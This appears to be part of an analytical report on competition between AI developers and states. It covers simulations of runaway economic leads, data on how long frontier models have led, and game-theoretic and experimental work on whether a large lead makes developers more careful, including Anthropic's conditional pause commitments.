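Across all eight combinations, 51 per cent of paths reached a 100-fold gap and 21 per cent headed back to parity. In the remaining 28 per cent, the feedbacks favoured the leader, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. A longer head start made extreme dominance more likely but hardly changed the share of paths that headed back to parity, because that share depends on the feedbacks.

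Of the 2,024 paths with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The loop from income to hardware accounted for another 80, which took longer, and the development flywheel accounted for 2. Flywheels usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, and reinvestment then became the main force.

These proportions depend heavily on the ranges. Every value of *λ*<sub>x</sub> between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so about 62 per cent of the paths, or roughly 2,500, had an intelligence explosion built in. Of these, 78 per cent ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance but accepted everything else in the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent.

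The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma started from estimates that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and used four. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for productivity and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He gives no measurement to support the quarter, and if only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also gives a constant speed at which the leader pulls away, but *λ*<sub>x</sub> multiplies the existing gap, so the model turns a steady gain into an accelerating one.

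Other values have even less evidence behind them. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for this kind of AI, and lets both range from 0 to 1. He also treats the catch-up rates as constant, although followers might try harder, or find more to copy, as they fall further behind. He notes that if they did, a gap that would otherwise grow without limit would become very large but stay finite.

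The model leaves out misuse, alignment failures (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control. It therefore contains no reason for a leader to slow down, and it cannot show whether a careful leader would stay ahead. The equations do suggest how caution would affect a lead. If a lead compounds, a leader that gives up half of it now will have roughly half the lead it would otherwise have had, measured in logarithms, at every later date. If the lead is fading anyway, giving up some of it for safety makes little difference in the long run. A leader with the most durable advantage may therefore think it has the most to lose by slowing down.

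### What the follower could do about it

For the paths that ended in a 100-fold gap, Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader became five times as rich. He compared two strategies. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware construction. *Ecosystem containment* uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the follower avoided a 100-fold gap by year 20.

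| Strategy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Medium-strength denial delayed the remaining cases by an average of 0.9 years with an intelligence explosion and 4.9 years without one, though the results without an explosion rest on only about 80 paths. Denial works better than containment because it weakens several links of the loop at once. But it has little effect on a self-reinforcing technology gap, partly because Sytsma made the direct effect small. Strong denial lowers *λ*<sub>x</sub>, which can be as high as 0.5, by 0.06.

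Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if the follower begins well before the leader is five times as rich, and the chance falls quickly after that. The conclusion is less convincing for the other cases, where strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

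In practice, the follower would struggle to deny the leader hardware, because the United States, which leads, and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. A follower that cannot do so by economic means might consider sabotage, and the finding that delay hurts the follower would then be a reason to strike early.

### Economic and strategic dominance

Sytsma chose the term *decisive economic advantage* to contrast with *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a position strong enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Bostrom's term describes how much power an actor has at a given moment, but an economy can have a decisive economic advantage while its lead is still small, provided that the lead will keep growing and the follower can do nothing effective about it.

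Economic dominance and strategic advantage can exist without each other. A state a hundred times richer than its rival has no strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense if the rival can still destroy its cities. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that many of China's nuclear systems are off computer networks, and doubt that even very advanced AI could disable them. Conversely, a state with a new weapon might subdue its rivals before becoming richer than them. Sytsma accepts that a strategic advantage can lead to an economic one, but leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military control.

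Economic dominance might therefore be enough to make rival companies give up, but not a rival state that still has its weapons.

### How long leaders have stayed ahead

So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score and records which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between February 2024 and June 2026. These 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

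The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover among companies because it also counts a developer replacing its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so the company led without a break for more than six months. By Epoch AI's scores and release dates, OpenAI had the top model from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

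In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by only 161.3 to 161.0, with several points of uncertainty around each score. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. So one company has often been slightly ahead, but since GPT-4 no company's published models have had a lead large enough to let the company stop for a year.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is a second measure of how fast followers catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the models, and many of the best come from China. According to Epoch AI, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

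Epoch gets the four-month figure by treating an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests.

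Other measurements mostly fall between three and ten months:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) | General ability in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
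| Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3, its successor | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In the general comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in cyber operations when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

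### How a leader speeds up its followers

The law professors Arbel and Tokson attribute the short leads to diffusion. Knowledge about AI is hard to contain, they argue, so a developer that races ahead often helps its competitors advance too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models, the Chinese company DeepSeek built on them, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made its R1 model.

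A leader can reveal a great deal to competitors without publishing its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release still showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that, on the WeirdML benchmark, R1 was the first really capable open model of its kind but did not fully catch up.

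Followers can also learn from a leader's model through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson also expect espionage to grow if the race intensifies, because AI companies protect their secrets less well than governments protect nuclear secrets.

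Arbel and Tokson name two technologies that have gone decades without spreading widely: stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Leads in these technologies rest on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers acquire only by practice, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. By the same reasoning, an AI lead built on chips and power stations should last longer than one built on clever methods. This agrees with Sytsma's simulations, in which reinvestment in hardware was the main source of extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion.

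A lead can grow even when followers speed up. Suppose a leader improves by 12 points a year on some scale of capability, and a follower copies each advance after four months. The follower is then 4 points behind. If the leader doubles its speed, the follower soon doubles its speed too, as Arbel and Tokson say, but it is now 8 points behind because the lag is still four months. Diffusion closes the gap in capability only if copying becomes quicker or the follower makes discoveries of its own.

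### Whether AI-assisted research is widening the gaps

In Sytsma's simulations, a leader pulls away from its followers mainly by using AI to help build AI, which Amodei believes has already begun. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a lasting lead, because returns to extra computing diminish and they expect the real limits to become hardware and electricity, where China has strengths. They report that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. A follower would also begin to accelerate once its own systems were good enough to help build AI.

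That last argument depends on timing. If the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has by then had six months of faster progress. Whether the follower can still close the gap depends on how strongly research reinforces itself. Sytsma's model represents this strength as *λ*<sub>x</sub>, and nobody has measured it.

The available figures show no clear break. The general lag of open models rose only from three months to four, and the earlier figure is an average over almost three years. In cyber operations, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months to between 4 and 7 by the middle of 2026, even though in April two closed models had made some of the largest jumps it had ever observed. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months came in October, but from different tests, so the two estimates do not show that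 the lag grew again.

Public rankings could miss the change for some time because, as Epoch AI notes, leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Several leading companies also have AI that can help with research. If it speeds them all up equally, their lead over everyone else will grow while the gaps between them stay the same.

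## Whether a large lead makes developers more careful

Since GPT-4, no company's published models have been far enough ahead to show what a developer does with a long lead. If the argument for a dominant leader is right, a long lead makes the developer more careful. For that to happen, the follower has to give up, and the leader has to know how far ahead it is and choose to use the extra time for safety.

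### How the gap limits the leader's precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

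A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It also measures the winner's advantage, since it is the difference in payoff between arriving first and second.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from overtaking is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

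*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore raises its safety level to Δ/*e* and stops there, or takes every precaution if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With *e* = 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The follower could still win with a safety level just below 0.05, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 (0.2 × 0.25). With a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75. The table shows the leader's chance of success for other values.

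| Gap (Δ) | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The gap and the safety level are in the same unit, so both can be converted into time. If full precautions would delay a project by ten months, a gap of 0.2 is a lead of two months. At *e* = 0.8 the leader spends two and a half months on safety, slightly more than its lead. It can do this because the follower also takes some precautions and does not want to win by dropping them. At *e* = 1 the leader can spend exactly two months, the length of its lead.

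This model is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a large lead makes a developer careful. But each team in the model makes only one choice and cannot invest to become more capable, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

### Whether a distant follower gives up

Real developers decide repeatedly how much to spend. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race with many steps, in which more effort raises a competitor's chance of completing the next step first. They found that both competitors try harder as the gap narrows, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

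For example, two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each is equally likely to complete the next step. The last column gives the difference the next step makes to each developer's expected winnings.

| Steps left for A | Steps left for B | A's chance of winning | At stake in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 87.5% | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 93.75% | 12.5 |

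When the developers are level, the next step decides who wins the whole prize. When B is two steps behind, A's chance of winning rises from 87.5 to 100 per cent if A completes the next step and falls to 75 per cent if B does. The difference is only 25 percentage points, so neither developer has reason to spend as much on that step as when they are level.

Costs discourage the follower further. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each developer would spend 20 in a level final round. Reaching that round is then worth 30, which is half the prize (50) minus the cost (20). If B is one step behind, winning the next step is worth 30 to B because it takes B from nothing to a level final round. The same step is worth 70 to A because A would win the full 100 instead of entering a round worth 30. Economists call the follower's loss of motivation the discouragement effect.

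A follower discouraged by a large lead may not become more careful, because safety work costs money and a developer that cuts its budget may cut safety too.

Another economic effect encourages followers to keep going. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces its existing profits. If a better model would raise a leader's yearly earnings from $10 billion to $12 billion, the leader gains $2 billion. A follower that earns $1 billion and could take the leader's position with that model gains $11 billion. This *replacement effect* gives a secure leader less reason to hurry, which supports the case for dominance, but it gives the follower more reason to catch up. Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found that disk drive makers were most likely to innovate when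 they trailed the leader.

The replacement effect shrinks if the leader fears losing its position. If the follower's success would cut the leader's profit from $10 billion to $1 billion, arriving first is worth $11 billion to the leader, the same as to the follower. The effect also shrinks when the prize is very large. For a technology worth $1,000 billion a year, the leader would gain $990 billion and the follower $999 billion. So a company that already earns a lot from AI would have almost as strong a motive as its rivals to reach transformative AI quickly.

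States have sometimes stayed out of races they could not win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, which faced greater hostility, built them. The treaty also offered peaceful nuclear technology, and breaking it risked retaliation, so how far behind Argentina and Brazil were explains only part of their restraint.

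*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If hostility is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will do this only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger gap never makes the race more dangerous.

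A follower that has lost hope of winning can also go on building dangerous systems. To allow for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, with at least half the weight on the winner. For example, if the winner's weight is 70 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 85 per cent when the winner takes every precaution and the loser takes half of them. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions slow it down just as much but it controls only part of the risk.

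### The race to become the leader

Economies of scale may make a leader safer once it is far ahead, but they also make first place more valuable. If developers expect the winner to undercut its rivals, attract their staff and outspend them from then on, they will compete hardest while first place is still undecided. Relying on a dominant leader to make the race safer could therefore make it most dangerous before any developer is dominant.

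The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the gap divided by the winner's advantage. If economies of scale double the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 but also double the winner's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5. The leader becomes more careful only if the gap grows proportionately more than the winner's advantage. At parity, the safety level is zero whenever arriving first brings any advantage.

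How much this matters depends on how long the close race lasts. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 2 per cent in a race that never produces a dominant leader, so the total risk over ten years is about 18 per cent. Now suppose that economies of scale raise the hazard rate to 8 per cent while the developers are close and lower it to 0.5 per cent once one dominates.

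| Years before one developer dominates | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 25% |

With these invented rates, dominance reduces the total risk only if it arrives within about two years. The objection is weaker where a clear leader already exists. It applies more to the race among the leading American companies, whose best published models were almost level in June 2026, than to the race between the United States and China, where the gap is larger.

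### Knowing how large the gap is

A leader that underestimates its lead will be less careful than it could be without losing the race. In the example with *e* = 0.8, a leader that mistakes a gap of 0.6 for one of 0.2 lowers its chance of success from 75 to 25 per cent. A leader that makes the opposite mistake chooses a safety level of 0.75, and a well-informed follower can overtake it with a level just below 0.55. The leader then loses the race, but a disaster is less likely than if it had known the true gap and cut its safety level to 0.25.

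Accurate information can therefore increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which everyone knows everything. Each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 0.8. (Adding teams usually raises the risk.)

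| Maximum capability, as a multiple of the cost of full precautions | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its position in the race is as likely to be ahead as behind. Half the time, it would win without cutting precautions, so cutting them would only add risk.

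When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, teams take risks if they are close in capability. Doubling a large maximum capability makes it about half as likely that two teams are close, but only a quarter as likely that both are weak. Public information therefore becomes more dangerous than private information when capabilities vary widely.

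These averages don't show what happens when a team learns that it has a large lead, which is the case that matters most for a dominant leader. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.78 if it knows only its own capability. It can take every precaution if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, but it cuts its safety level to 0.125 if it learns that the rival's is 1.3. Publishing the results of capability tests would therefore make a large lead safer and a small one more dangerous. A developer could try to publish only when it is far ahead, but rivals would soon learn to infer from its silence that the gap was small.

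Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by giving a state that is ahead by *d*, after subtracting safety, a chance of winning of

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With *d* = 0.2, the chance of winning is 55 per cent at *m* = 1, 77 per cent at *m* = 6 and 98 per cent at *m* = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the chance of winning. In the paper's main example, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the danger of discovering a small one.

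Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become more certain about how to build a technology. An AI race based on well-understood scaling laws might therefore be more decisive than one that depends on an unpredictable discovery.

Several leaders and followers in past races have misjudged their positions. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

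Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show the danger of private information. The case is also evidence against the idea that followers give up, because the United States believed it was far behind and responded by speeding up. A rich state with a hostile rival may react to a large gap quite differently from a company that has to earn a profit.

The race for the atomic bomb shows the same uncertainty about a rival's progress. Fear of a German bomb pushed the American project forward even though one of its physicists, Edward Teller, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. AI companies also have trouble judging how far ahead or behind they are, because a rival may not have released its best model.

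### An experiment with human participants

There is little direct evidence on how a developer's position in a race affects its caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, reports an experiment in which people played the race game described earlier, where unsafe development moves a company forward faster. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed it.

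Unsafe development also earned more points in each round than safe development did, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The winner received another 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. If the maximum was 60 per cent, for instance, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

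The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people with a greater taste for risk would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe development more often than the other groups.

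The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not registered in advance. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

The effect of position was weaker. When both players had just been safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations found no sign that participants who were ahead were more careful in general.

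The rules also encouraged losing participants to be reckless. As *Humans Are More Diverse* explains, a player who finished behind never faced the setback and kept all the points from earlier rounds. Someone with no hope of winning therefore did best by choosing unsafe development every time. A real developer that falls behind and gives up, however, can save money by slowing down, and it would suffer from its own accidents. Language models playing the same game showed no common pattern in how they responded to being ahead or behind.

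The experiment modestly supports the idea that falling behind makes people less careful. It cannot show whether a very large gap makes a follower give up, because a losing participant gained nothing by slowing down.

### What a leader does with spare time

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader without a close rival takes every precaution, since nothing else gives it a reason to hurry. Real developers want revenue, governments want military advantages, and patients want new medicines. Suppose that the delay from full precautions would destroy 80 per cent of the value of success. Ignoring rivals altogether, the leader's expected payoff is then

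*s*(1 − 0.8*s*),

which is highest at *s* = 0.625. Such a leader accepts a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster however far ahead it is.

A developer with a large lead still has other reasons to be careless. It would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and it may need income from new models to stay ahead.

A project can also keep its pace after its rival has dropped out. Daniel Ellsberg observed in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The people in charge may find new reasons to hurry, or they may keep to a schedule they set when the race was close.

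A leader could reduce this uncertainty by promising in advance to use its lead for safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

One developer, Anthropic, has made such a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of which took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. An appendix therefore makes several commitments depend on what competitors do.

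| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
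| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A *highly capable* model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI. For AI research, Anthropic's test is whether the model could allow two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, to happen in one year.

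The table has no row that requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic can then keep developing, much as the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues cuts its precautions when the gap is small. The first row requires restraint only while Anthropic has a significant lead. The policy gives no figure for this, but if the company were eight months ahead and regarded three months as the smallest significant lead, a full stop would last at most five months while its rivals kept moving at the same speed.

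Uncertainty also weakens the promise. The first commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, so Anthropic is free to continue if a rival's progress is hidden or uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Leads as small as those between the best published models in June 2026 would hardly meet the condition.

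The earlier promise had weaknesses too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the argument that the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerously capable, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the new version moves away from hard commitments. He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments.

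If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high risk across the industry and justifies this partly by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in a risk report and publish a version of it. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules expose the reasoning to criticism but don't require Anthropic to pause.

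In a policy update that took effect on 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. That autumn it delayed training a flagship model, although public rankings in June had shown no company far ahead. This suggests that developers may slow down even without an overwhelming lead.

If all the leading developers adopted the same appendix while they were roughly level, the result would depend on whether they started with strong safeguards. If they all did, each would have to match the others' safeguards, but if none did, none would have to pause. Their promises would therefore leave them in a trust dilemma.

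## Whether fewer developers make the race slower and safer

Economies of scale can give one developer a large lead or leave only a few developers in the market, and either can happen without the other. If the only two companies in a market have equally good models, there are few developers but no leader. In 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors even though there were many of them.

The size of the lead determines how long the leader can pause before a follower overtakes it. The number of developers also matters, because each new rival makes every other developer less likely to win and leaves each in control of a smaller part of the total danger. A merger between two followers would reduce the number of developers but could shrink the leader's lead.

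### How developers divide their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

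A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Several developers split a fixed pool of resources equally. Each puts a fraction *θ* of its share into speed and the rest into safety, and its chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to the amount it puts into speed. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *θ*. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. If there is one, every developer loses 50, whoever caused it. Payoffs are discounted by 5 per cent a year, and AGI would take two years on average if the whole pool went into speed.

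Winning is worth 100(1 − *θ*) − 50*θ*, or 100 − 150*θ*, to a developer. Extra speed makes winning more likely but also makes the developer's own system more dangerous, which reduces the value of a little more speed to 100 − 300*θ*. A developer that wins also gives up whatever it could expect from letting the race go on. It therefore adds speed until

100 − 300*θ* = *U*,

where *U* is the expected value of the race to that developer. With more rivals, each developer wins less often and suffers more disasters that it did not cause. *U* falls, and *θ* has to rise to match it.

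| Developers sharing the pool | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 11.3 years | 73 |
| 2 | 28% | 7.2 years | 22 |
| 4 | 33% | 6.0 years | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 5.6 years | −10 |

Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few rivals. Going from one developer to two adds 10 percentage points, and going from four to eight adds less than 3.

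### Why companies race towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each company expects to gain from AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level, which is four in the example. Above that level, companies race even though each expects to lose.

Dziuda explains the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. She says a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. With eight developers in the example, each can expect to lose 10 when AGI arrives. If one dropped out, the other seven would still have about a 36 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the company that left would lose 50 if they did. Its expected loss would be 18, and it would have no chance of winning the prize.

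This could explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

The critical number in the example is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from a disaster. It is 12 if each developer loses 10 in a disaster and 3 if each loses 100. A worse disaster therefore makes developers more likely to race towards an expected loss, although each also spends more on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which companies decide when to invest and deploy. It describes a "suicide region", where competition makes companies deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. A higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region. Well-designed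 liability can still deter unsafe deployment in that model.

### When more resources make AGI safer

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of companies. More resources lower the risk below the critical number and raise it above. The example behaves in the same way:

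| Developers | Chance of disaster with half the resources | With the original resources | With double the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.4% | 35.9% | 36.3% |

When developers expect to gain from AGI, extra resources bring the gain sooner and raise *U*. Each developer then has more to lose by rushing, so it spends a larger share of its resources on safety. When developers expect a loss, extra resources bring the loss sooner and lower *U*. Winning then looks better by comparison, so each developer spends a larger share on speed.

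A limit on compute or another resource can therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. In the example, halving resources raises the risk by almost 4 percentage points with a single developer and lowers it by only half a point with eight. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors, then giving those that remain enough support to work on both safety and capability.

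It is hard to say whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because nobody has measured how the leading developers value the prize or the disaster. A limit on resources also delays AGI however many developers there are, and the delay could be worth some extra risk per system if people use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

The model also supports two policies that leave the number of private companies unchanged. A company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too. A public project that puts safety before speed can have the same effect, even though it adds a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies help in some circumstances.

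### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the value of delay. His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when three developers race, and 69 months when a common rule sets the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

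Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower developer is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer exposed to the danger from its existing models. Delay is worthwhile when the better preparation reduces danger more than the longer exposure adds to it.

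A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits. If no catastrophe happens, each developer keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

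Gan measures the benefit of delay as the *value of a month*, the reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A racing developer accepts another month only if this value is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, the threshold equals *r*, or 0.25 per cent a month.

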